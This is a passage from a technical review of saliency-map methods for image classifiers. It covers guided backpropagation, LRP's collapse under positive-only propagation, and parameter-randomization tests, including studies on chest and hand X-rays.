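where the bracket is 1 if the filter fires on the patch and 0 otherwise. For the plain gradient, $h(V)=V$. For guided backpropagation, $h(V)=\max(V,0)$. The weights $V_i$ and $w_i$ are independent, so with many filters the sum approaches the average of $h(V)$ multiplied by the average of $[w^Ty>0]\,w$.

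To find the second average, split each filter into two parts. One part points along the patch and has length $g$, which may be negative, and the other part, $r$, is perpendicular to the patch:

$$w = g\,\frac{y}{\|y\|} + r, \qquad w^Ty = g\,\|y\|$$

The filter fires exactly when $g$ is positive, whatever $r$ is. Since $r$ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, it averages to zero. The part along the patch does not, because the ReLU has removed all the negative values of $g$:

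$$\mathbb{E}\big[[w^Ty>0]\,w\big] = \frac{y}{\|y\|}\int_0^\infty \frac{g}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,c}\,e^{-g^2/2c^2}\,dg = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The average of the activated filters therefore points in the same direction as the patch. With $c=1$ and a two-pixel patch (3, 4), the average is about (0.24, 0.32), a smaller copy of the patch.

The strength of this copy depends on the average of $h(V)$. For the plain gradient the average is zero, because positive and negative weights cancel, so the copy vanishes and only random fluctuations remain. For guided backpropagation it is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, because the backward ReLU has removed the negative weights. This value is the same for every logit, so the map is the same for every class. Reassembling the patches gives roughly the input image.

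An earlier version of the proof gives an average of $[w^Ty>0]\,w$ that is twice as large, because it averages over only the filters that fire, leaving out the half that contribute zeros. Nie and colleagues corrected the proof and thanked Leon Sixt, the first author of *When Explanations Lie*, for pointing out an error. The correction doesn't change the conclusion, because scaling the map for display removes any constant factor.

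The word "roughly" covers another simplification. To get from the patches to the image, Nie and colleagues assume that every patch has the same length $\|y\|$. Without this assumption, a pixel's score is its brightness multiplied by the sum of $1/\|y\|$ over the patches that contain it. For the row of pixels above, with patches of three, the scores are

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
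| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Score | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The bright area is five times as bright as the dark one, but both get the same score, so only the step between them is visible. If the images are centred on zero, areas darker than the average get −1.73 instead, so light and dark remain distinct but most of the shading is lost. This may partly explain why maps from untrained networks look more like outline drawings than photographs.

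### Filter size, max pooling and depth

The proof requires enough filters for the averages to settle. Nie and colleagues use a bound under which the number needed grows as $p/\epsilon^2$, where $p$ is the number of weights in a filter and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has $p=27$, so an error of 0.1 gives 2,700. Because the bound omits some factors, they put the requirement at no more than the order of 1,000. In practice, fewer filters are enough for a recognizable picture. For filters of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, the formula gives 14,700, but 256 filters produced a clear image of a cat.

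The same formula explains why the edge-like picture depends on convolution. In a fully connected network, each unit receives all $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ numbers in the image, so the formula requires about 15 million units. With 4,096 hidden units, guided backpropagation gave noise. Even when Nie and colleagues shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, the result was worse than with a convolutional network of 64 filters.

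They tested the theory on networks with random weights and a photograph of a tabby cat:

| Random network | Gradient map | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4,096 hidden units | noise | noise | noise |
| One convolutional layer, 256 filters | noise | noise | cat |
| The same with max pooling | noise | cat | cat |
| VGG-16 | noise | cat | cat |

Without max pooling, DeconvNet produces noise because its rule ignores whether a filter fired. It averages all the filters, including those that point away from the patch, and they cancel out. Max pooling fixes this because unpooling passes values only to the units that held the maximum, and those have usually fired. If each of the four units in a window were independently on or off with equal probability, all four would be off only 1 time in 16.

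Max pooling is an imperfect substitute for the forward ReLU mask. It selects one unit in each window even if none fired, and it drops all but the strongest if several fired. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches cause the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

Adding layers changes little, because the values that arrive at the first layer of a deep random network are still approximately normal with an average of zero. The last row of the table is consistent with this. ResNet-50 gave similar results, but with a faint grid pattern over the pictures. Nie and colleagues suspected that the network's skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers, cause the grid, but they did not investigate further.

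### From random to trained weights

The proof does not apply to a trained network, because its weights are no longer random. Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image when the weights are trained. First-layer filters in a trained network mostly detect edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and does not appear in the map. Higher layers remove further patches. The rest of the image appears in the map whichever class the user selects.

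Their evidence for the class part of this argument is weak. They plotted histograms of the weights into two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found them nearly identical, and inferred that the two units have nearly the same map. But a histogram shows how often each weight value occurs, not which input each weight belongs to, so two units with identical histograms can respond to different features.

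An experiment with partly trained networks supports the conclusion better. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they extended the trained part from the first convolutional layer to the last convolutional block, guided backpropagation removed more and more of the background. Also loading trained weights into the fully connected layers, which choose between the classes, barely changed the map.

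They also did the reverse, randomizing one layer and keeping the trained weights in all the others. A random first layer made the map blurry, a random layer in the third block left much of the background in place, and a random layer in the fifth block made little difference. This agrees with the corrected results of the parameter randomization test. Sixt and colleagues, who later analysed other modified backpropagation rules, report that their results for guided backpropagation agree with Nie and colleagues' theory.

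Nie and colleagues also altered a picture of a panda very slightly, in a way calculated to mislead VGG-16, until the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed nearly the same. This would be expected if those two methods redraw the input, since a person can hardly tell the two pictures apart.

### When the network really does use edges

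Another reviewer of the draft by Adebayo and colleagues gave the strongest reply to the edge-detector comparison, finding the resemblance unsurprising because neural networks also process edges and shapes. Image classifiers usually rely on outlines, so a map that shows outlines may be accurate. The reviewer suggested measuring the correlation between edges and maps to see whether networks favour the edges that matter for the answer.

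Another way to examine the reply is to use a network that needs something other than outlines. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, made grey images that each contained one uniform circle among dozens of small squares. The class depended irregularly on the circle's brightness. For example, circles in the ranges 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240 all belonged to the same class. A convolutional network reached 98.2% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for always giving the same answer. The same architecture still reached 97.6% on images whose pixels had been randomly rearranged, which left no outlines.

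Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy first tried guided backpropagation, but thought it tended to emphasize edges whether or not the output depended on them. They kept its rule of discarding negative contributions, but their derivative measures how the output responds to a small pattern added to a whole patch, rather than to a change in one pixel. The patterns are the principal components of image patches. On many test images, the resulting maps highlighted the interior of the circle, far from its edge.

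The example is not conclusive, because the published maps are selected and the circles lie on a black background. The change in brightness at a circle's edge equals the circle's brightness, so a network could also determine the right class from the edge. The example does show that an edge-heavy map is poor evidence of whether a network relies on outlines, since guided backpropagation tends to produce such maps both for networks that use outlines and for networks that could do without them.

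### What the architecture contributes without training

A map that changes little after randomization may also reflect the network's architecture, which can help process images even without training on a data set. Adebayo and colleagues cite research in which a randomly initialized network, fitted to a single damaged picture, removed noise from it or filled in missing parts.

Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, measured how well an untrained network's activations locate objects. They summed the activation grids of the last convolutional layer, kept the cells above the average, and drew a box around them. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes for ImageNet and CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

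| Source of the box | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 51.9 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50, random | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| ResNet-50, random, sigmoid instead of ReLU | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| VGG-16, random | 40.8 | 33.5 |
| Vision transformer, random | 40.5 | 31.9 |
| EdgeBox, which proposes boxes from edges | 31.8 | 32.7 |
| The whole image | 38.8 | 19.1 |

The random ResNet-50 came within four percentage points of the trained one on both datasets. Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects and that ReLUs are more likely to switch off units in regions without texture, especially after many layers. The sigmoid, which never outputs zero, did much worse on birds but only slightly worse on ImageNet. Smooth functions that suppress negative values worked about as well as the ReLU or better. Deeper networks also did better than shallow ones. For some architectures,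 the advantage over simply drawing a box around the whole picture was small. A random VGG-16 gained only two points on ImageNet.

These results make the parameter randomization test harder to interpret. If both the trained and the random network respond most strongly where the object is, an accurate map of each could highlight the same region, and a similarity score above zero would not prove that the method ignores the weights. But the results do not show that guided backpropagation explains a class, because Cao and Wu's procedure uses no class information and kept its accuracy when the weights were random. They ran the same comparison with class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights the grids by the classifier's own weights. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 52.9% to 33.8%, below that of a box around the whole image.

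Training can even make a map focus less on the object. *ConwayNet* (2026) studies digit-recognition networks with and without lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring units suppress one another. It scores the maps with a log-ratio that is positive when they highlight the digit more than the background. Untrained networks already scored 0.89 with lateral inhibition and 1.09 without it. Training sharpened the focus on the digit in networks with lateral inhibition but lowered the score to 0.47 in those without it.

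## Why some methods ignore a network's later layers, 2019 to 2025

The proof by Nie and colleagues covers guided backpropagation, whose backward ReLU discards negative values. LRP and its relatives have no such ReLU, yet Sixt and colleagues found that most of them fail the parameter randomization test in much the same way. Of the eight modified backpropagation methods they examined, only DeepLIFT passed. The maps from the other seven hardly depended on the weights of the later layers. They attribute this to the backward pass multiplying many non-negative matrices together.

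### Passing back only positive scores

Basic LRP shares out a unit's relevance in proportion to what each unit below it contributed, and some of those contributions are negative. A popular variant, the $z^+$-rule, ignores the negative ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\,R_j$$

The superscript + replaces negative numbers with zero. For each unit $j$, the fractions form one column of a table $Z^+$, and the column adds up to 1. With one table per layer, the relevance of the pixels is

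$$R^0 = Z_1^+\,Z_2^+\cdots Z_n^+\,R^n$$

where $Z_1^+$ belongs to the layer nearest the pixels. $R^n$ holds the logit of the chosen class and zeros for all the others, so choosing another class changes only this last vector.

Suppose every layer has two units and the same table, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so each unit passes 70% of its relevance to one unit below and 30% to the other. The backward pass starts from (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other. These vectors are at right angles, the largest angle possible between vectors without negative entries.

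| Layers passed | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 44° |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) | 18° |
| 3 | (0.532, 0.468) | (0.468, 0.532) | 7° |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1° |

After five layers, a viewer could not tell the two maps apart. But a 30° rotation, whose matrix has columns (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), turns both vectors by the same angle, so they stay at right angles after any number of layers. This is possible only because one of the matrix's entries is negative.

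### The shrinking cone

The theorem by Sixt and colleagues concerns an endless sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ of limited size that approaches a limit. The limit must not have a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. The product then converges to a matrix of rank 1:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\,\gamma^T$$

Every column of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of the same vector, here $c$. Multiplying the matrix by any vector $v$ therefore gives $c$ times a single number, $\gamma^T v$. The later layers affect the result only through this number. Scaling the map for display removes the number's size, so the later layers can at most reverse the map's sign.

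The columns of the first matrix are vectors that span a cone within the positive directions. Each column of its product with the next matrix is a sum of these vectors with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. The new columns span a narrower cone, and multiplying by further matrices narrows it toward a single direction.

The first step of the proof makes this exact. Let $s_n$ be the smallest cosine between any two columns of the product of $n$ matrices, let $v_i$ be those columns scaled to length 1, and let $a$ and $b$ be the weights that combine them into two columns of the next product. The cosine between the new columns is

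$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j)}{\|\sum_i a_i v_i\|\;\|\sum_j b_j v_j\|}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,s_n}{(\sum_i a_i)(\sum_j b_j)} = s_n$$

Replacing each $v_i \cdot v_j$ with $s_n$ can only shrink the numerator, because no weight is negative. The denominator can only grow, because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. The smallest cosine therefore never falls, and since it cannot exceed 1, it converges. The rest of the proof shows that the limit is below 1 only in the excluded cases.

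One such case is the identity matrix, which passes each unit's relevance down without mixing it with any other unit's. Convolutions come close to this. A 1 by 1 pixel filter never mixes different places in the image, so the collapse happens separately at each place. Filters of 3 by 3 pixels overlap and mix neighbouring places, but more slowly than a fully connected layer.

The theorem describes an infinite product, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers of weights, so the speed of the collapse matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the sizes found in VGG-16. Chains of matrices without negative entries collapsed exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, the columns pointed in the same direction to within rounding error. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed the collapse only a little.

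### Which methods collapse

| Method | What it passes back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | positive and negative shares | no collapse |
| LRP-α1β0, Excitation backpropagation | positive shares only (the $z^+$-rule) | collapse follows from the theorem |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | positive shares, with another non-negative rule at the pixels | collapse follows from the theorem |
| LRP-α2β1 | twice the positive shares minus the negative ones | collapse in experiments |
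| LRP-α5β4 | five times the positive shares minus four times the negative ones | collapse on ResNet-50, weaker on VGG-16 |
| PatternAttribution | weights multiplied by patterns from the data | slower collapse in experiments |
| DeepLIFT | positive and negative scores that can mix | no collapse |

Basic LRP avoids the collapse because, in a ReLU network, it equals gradient times input. The α and β variants weight the positive and negative shares separately. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet but α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. α1β0, the variant recommended for deeper networks, is the one certain to collapse. Giving the negative shares more weight, as α5β4 does, weakens the collapse on VGG-16 but makes the maps noisier.

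PatternAttribution had passed every version of the constant-shift test. Its patterns come from the covariance of a layer's inputs. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a covariance matrix turns it towards the direction in which the data vary most, and the formula for a pattern performs one such multiplication. The patterns for different neurons therefore point in similar directions. This largely explains the collapse of PatternNet, which passes scores back through the patterns alone. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution collapses, but they measured a collapse using a single set of patterns.

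Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad fail for a different reason. They add filtering to the backward pass; RectGrad, for example, zeroes the weakest scores at each ReLU. This filtering depends on the values arriving from later layers, so the backward pass is no longer a product of fixed matrices and the theorem does not apply. Nie and colleagues had already analysed this problem for guided backpropagation.

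DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar and two colleagues published in 2017, compares each unit's output with its output for a reference input and passes the differences back. It keeps positive scores $R^+$ and negative scores $R^-$ apart, but lets each feed the other. For a unit whose output is above its reference value, the positive score is

$$R^+_{\text{below}} = (W^+)^T R^+ + (W^-)^T R^-$$

where $W^+$ holds the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. A negative score that passes through a negative weight becomes positive evidence. To check that this mixing matters, Sixt and colleagues removed it, so that positive scores passed only through positive weights and negative scores only through negative ones. The altered DeepLIFT collapsed about as fast as the $z^+$-rule. Because only the mixing had changed, this ablation is good evidence that negative values are what prevents the collapse.

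Users of deep Taylor decomposition often cited its mathematical justification as a reason to trust it. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examined that justification. The method approximates each neuron's relevance by a linear function around a reference point, which is valid only if the point lies in the region around the input where the network is a single linear function. The method does not ensure this, and in a random three-layer network, every rule tested picked some points outside the region. If the reference points do not change with the input, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input, but if they do, a suitable choice of points can justify any map. The theory therefore permits the $z^+$-rule but gives no reason to prefer it.

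### The evidence on real networks

Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images and three networks: a small CIFAR-10 classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In the random-logit test, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The collapsing methods gave nearly identical maps, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the difference between the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" was visible only on a greatly magnified scale.

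Cascading randomization split the methods into the same two groups. The SSIM of the collapsing methods stayed close to 1 even after randomization reached the convolutional layers. For deep Taylor decomposition and LRP-α1β0, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the inverted map and kept the higher score. This choice fits the theory, in which only sign and scale can change. Under a signed rank correlation, however, a reversed map would have counted as the greatest possible change.

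Their third measure, cosine similarity convergence, does not change the weights. It replaces the scores at a chosen layer with two sets of random numbers, propagates both back to the pixels, and measures the cosine between them at each layer. With five random vectors for each image, this gave 1,000 backward paths. All the methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99 except basic LRP, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, LRP-α5β4. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the median for LRP-α1β0 was above 0.999999, so the problem does not require a very deep network.

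In convolutional layers, the measure compares the two sets of scores separately at each place in the image. It can therefore be 1 everywhere even if one map is brighter on the left and the other on the right. The random-logit test and the randomization test compare whole maps, so they can detect this difference.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab independently reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) by comparing each method with a version that keeps negative values. On VGG-16, they computed maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes and correlated the maps' edge patterns (HOG).

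| Positive values only | Correlation | Negative values kept | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | Gradient map | 0.44 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | RectGrad with large negative values | 0.72 |
| LRP with the $z^+$-rule | 0.99 | Basic LRP | 0.59 |

The versions with negative values were also sensitive to randomization. Grad-CAM showed the same pattern, and its correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.69 when Khakzar and colleagues took absolute values before adding up the grids. They cautioned that a lower correlation does not prove that a map explains the class, because the gradient maps for two classes still looked alike in many photographs.

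*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) shows how a score can hide the problem. It measured the distance between maps for two classes, and deep Taylor decomposition scored higher than guided backpropagation. This was because, when only one of the two classes had a negative logit, its map was entirely zero, which made the distance large. When both logits had the same sign, the two maps were almost the same.

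Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why few researchers had noticed that some methods ignore later layers. First, without a ground truth, researchers can easily blame the network for a strange map. Second, the standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture, so a map that highlights the main object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain.

### Composite and contrastive rules

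Developers of LRP had noticed that its maps hardly changed with the class and had proposed fixes before the theorem appeared. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) recommended a composite of basic LRP in the fully connected layers, where the class is decided, and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers.

The composite helps on VGG-16, where the maps now change with the class and with the weights of the top layers. But Sixt and colleagues found that the scores begin to collapse as soon as the backward pass enters the convolutional layers. The fully connected layers can brighten or dim a region but cannot change the details inside it. Sixt and Landgraf give the example of a last convolutional layer with 8 by 8 cells, where the class can only rescale a fixed pattern on an 8 by 8 grid. Like Guided Grad-CAM, the composite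 can point a viewer to the cat instead of the dog, but it cannot show which of the cat's features mattered.

The composite did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network has only one fully connected layer, and an averaging step sends the same values back to every cell of the last 7 by 7 grid. A few 3 by 3 filters then cover almost the whole grid, so the scores mix and collapse across the whole image.

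Contrastive LRP, from *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. It scales each map by its sum first and drops negative results:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max\big(0,\; n(R_{\text{class}}) - n(R_{\text{others}})\big)$$

In the two-unit example, the subtraction gives (0.505, 0.495) − (0.495, 0.505) = (0.010, −0.010). Dropping the negative score and rescaling turns this into (1, 0), which separates the classes perfectly even though only 1% of the difference between them remained. With 16 such layers, the difference would be about 0.0000004, close to the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the subtraction does not fix the underlying collapse.

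The subtraction has other limits. The 2018 paper acknowledges that its maps for similar classes remain similar. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) constructs a small network in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the correct unit, so the map assigns relevance to the wrong input. Even so, *EVO-LRP* (2025), which tunes LRP's rules by evolutionary search, subtracts an all-class map to isolate what is specific to one class.

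Contrastive excitation backpropagation makes a smaller change, subtracting shares based on the negative weights in the final layer only. This makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but Sixt and colleagues say this sensitivity would disappear again in a network with more fully connected layers.

These findings do not discredit every LRP rule. The theorem does not cover LRP-ε, which is basic LRP with a small stabilizing constant, or LRP-γ, which favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. In 2026, *Playing the network backward* still ranked LRP-ε first on VGG-16 and LRP-γ first on ResNet-50 when it removed pixels and measured the effect on the output.

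### A map can find the right object and still ignore the answer

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, doubted that the collapse matters in practice. They used a network that answers questions about rendered scenes of coloured shapes, such as what colour a particular sphere is, and measured how much of each map's total score fell on the object in question. LRP placed 85% there, guided backpropagation 58%, the plain gradient 49% and Grad-CAM 9%. The best LRP variant used α1β0 in every hidden layer. Their network had 12 layers, and they suggested that the collapse might dominate only in very deep networks.

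They also questioned the demand that maps differ between classes. An image classifier detects all the important features of a photograph whatever the answer, and only its last linear layer turns them into class scores, so similar maps for different classes are unsurprising. The argument is reasonable for a user who wants to know what the network detected, but not for one who wants to know why it answered "cat" rather than "dog", because that depends on that last layer, which the map ignores.

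Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the experiment and compared 1,000 maps. When they produced the LRP-α1β0 map for a wrong answer, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", it did not visibly change. When they asked a different question, the map highlighted other objects. Both results follow from the network's design. The network combines the question with the image features partway up, so the question affects the activations the map depends on, but the answer emerges only in the last layers. The high scores are therefore genuine but do not show that the map explains the answer. If a developer retrained the final layers to answer "sphere" where they had answered "cube", the map would stay the same.

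Sixt and colleagues accept that a collapsing method can suit some tasks, as in a study that used LRP-α1β0 to find evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Simple local features are enough to predict the disease, and because it affects the whole brain, a scan contains little evidence against it. The limitation is more serious for photographs. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that ImageNet networks rely more on texture than on shape and may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Modified backpropagation methods, however, tend to highlight contours.

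### Maps as a record of the information that gets through

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, object that each existing theory covers only some methods, although the maps look much alike. They propose that these maps show the information from the input that the network used, rather than scoring how much each pixel mattered.

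Their theory covers any backward rule that deletes terms from the gradient calculation so that the scores agree better with the activations of the layer below. They call this a negative filtering rule. Guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the $z^+$-rule are all examples. They measure agreement by alignment, the cosine between a map and the input.

Nie and colleagues had shown that a random network with one hidden layer roughly redraws its input, and their first theorem extends this result to all these rules. The weights need not follow a normal distribution, as long as every direction is equally likely. The second theorem shows that if a layer's weight vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, scores that match the layer's activations produce a map at least as well aligned with the input as the map from random scores. Filtering in one layer therefore helps the next,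 and randomizing the top layers does not disturb the process.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16. They replaced the gradient rule with a filtering rule one layer at a time, starting at the top, and alignment rose as they replaced more layers. Passing back the activations themselves gave the best alignment. Random networks aligned better than trained ones, whose weight vectors are further from perpendicular to one another and vary more in length.

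Zheng and colleagues compared the theories in two other experiments. Weights drawn from a ring, which favour no direction, gave about the same alignment as normally distributed weights, and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 gave much less. This supports the first theorem but does not contradict Nie and colleagues, whose proof covers only normally distributed weights. Zheng and colleagues also deleted most of the upper layers' weights instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to the fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content, which Zheng and colleagues count against the rank-1 explanation. But deleting so many weights can create the zero columns and perpendicular columns that the theorem excludes, so the result is compatible with both theories.

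They also tested whether activation size matters by starting the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest 10% that were not zero. From high layers, the two maps were the same. They take this as evidence that large activations do not cause the insensitivity, but a collapsed product would also give the same map from any starting point.

Zheng and colleagues fed guided backpropagation maps back into a network as images and measured how closely the class evidence in the last layer matched the evidence from the original photographs. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the maps fell into two groups, those that reproduced the original evidence and those that did not. The network's original answer was more often correct in the first group. They also tested networks with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer.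 The map alone reproduced the decision for two kinds of trigger but not for two others, apparently because those triggers work only together with the rest of the picture.

Neither theorem applies directly to the trained networks in these experiments, since one requires random weights and the other requires conditions that trained weights do not meet. The experiments also do not justify calling the maps "information used", because they show only which parts of the input remain after filtering in the lower layers. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals remain after this filtering, and the last layers determine which one the network predicts.

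## Randomization tests in medical imaging, from 2018

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on a bone-age X-ray from a competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Competitors received several thousand X-rays of children's hands and built networks to estimate each patient's age in months. Guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps of one hand for a trained Inception v4 network and a fully random one. Either map could have convinced a doctor, because radiologists judge bone age from the shapes of the hand bones, so an outline of those bones looks like the right evidence.

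The software fault probably affects this figure, because full randomization includes the early layers. Sixt and colleagues confirmed the fault for the junco photograph but did not mention the X-ray. A correct program should have given a different map for the random network, though the hand would probably still have been visible.

### Chest X-rays, 2020

In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran both randomization tests on chest X-rays from another RSNA competition, for which experts had drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia. They used Adebayo's own code for the cascade. For the label test, they flipped labels at random and retrained the network. They measured each map's overlap with the boxes using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Grad-CAM changed most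 in both tests. Smoothed integrated gradients, the gradient map, and XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients scores over regions of the image, did not degrade significantly in either.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, published a larger study the same year, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They dropped the label test and compared eight methods, using 14,863 X-rays from the pneumonia competition and 10,675 from a competition on pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Inception v3 classified both sets well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.936 for pneumonia and 0.889 for pneumothorax, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

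They judged each method by four criteria:

1. Localization: the map should mark the diseased area better than an average of all the areas that experts had marked in the training and validation images.
2. Sensitivity to weights: the map should change when a cascade makes Inception v3 random.
3. Repeatability: two separately trained Inception v3 networks should give similar maps.
4. Reproducibility: Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, a different architecture, should give similar maps.

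The 2018 test had no pass mark, so they set one for the second criterion. They averaged the SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, each pair from two different X-rays. A method passed if the SSIM between its maps for the trained and fully randomized networks was below this average.

| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM after randomization | Pass mark | Result | Pneumonia: SSIM after randomization | Pass mark | Result |
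|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.250 | 0.239 | fail | 0.173 | 0.200 | pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | fail | 0.253 | 0.315 | pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | fail | 0.230 | 0.212 | fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 | 0.501 | fail | 0.324 | 0.600 | pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | pass | 0.369 | 0.542 | pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | fail | 0.723 | 0.646 | fail |
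| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | pass | 0.234 | 0.299 | pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | pass | 0.494 | 0.564 | pass |

Guided backpropagation passed on both data sets, after failing in 2018. Its SSIM fell below the threshold for passing only when the cascade reached the first layer, which agrees with the corrected results. The pass is therefore due to the first layer's filters and does not show that the map depends on the layers that make the diagnosis.

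Some of the other results could easily have been different. On pneumothorax, guided backpropagation passed by 0.004 and Grad-CAM by 0.005, but with 50 pairs and published standard deviations of 0.076 and 0.106, their pass marks are uncertain by about 0.011 and 0.015. The gradient map had the lowest SSIM of any method on that data set but still failed, because its pass mark was also very low.

The team's two papers also reached different results on pneumonia, where the gradient map and smoothed integrated gradients failed in the short paper but passed in the longer one. The short paper used rank correlation and Dice scores with no threshold for passing, and its network was more accurate, so either difference could explain the change.

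### Finding the disease and giving the same answer twice

Arun and colleagues scored localization by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the diseased area, and recall is the share of the diseased area that the map highlights. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted changes. For comparison, they trained two networks to locate the disease directly, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia.

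| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to localize | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the experts' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI beat the average marking, which is the same for every patient, yet it failed the randomization test on both data sets. XRAI's maps did depend on training, since they located the disease significantly better with trained weights than with random ones, but the part that changed was too small to lower SSIM enough for XRAI to pass. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad passed the randomization test, although its maps overlapped the boxes better for the random network than for the trained one.

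XRAI was also the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. Arun and colleagues suggest that summing scores over regions smooths out differences between networks. Repeatability and sensitivity to weights conflict here, since an edge detector would be perfectly repeatable but would fail every randomization test.

The repeatability scores are a useful control because they compare two normally trained networks. On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps from two trained networks had an SSIM of 0.643, while its maps from a trained network and the randomized copy had an SSIM of 0.814, so retraining the network changed the map more than randomizing it did. The gap was wider for SmoothGrad, with scores of 0.176 and 0.565. SSIM must therefore depend on something besides what the networks learned, perhaps flat areas in the random network's maps.

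The threshold for repeatability, an SSIM of 0.5, is also too low. On pneumonia, Grad-CAM maps of two different patients had an average SSIM of 0.542. Grad-CAM could therefore pass even if two networks' maps of the same patient were no more similar than one network's maps of different patients.

No method met all four criteria on either data set. Arun and colleagues recommended training a detection or segmentation network if the aim is to find the disease. The journal version, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), also requires a trustworthy method to be sensitive to random weights.

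### Later studies, with other verdicts

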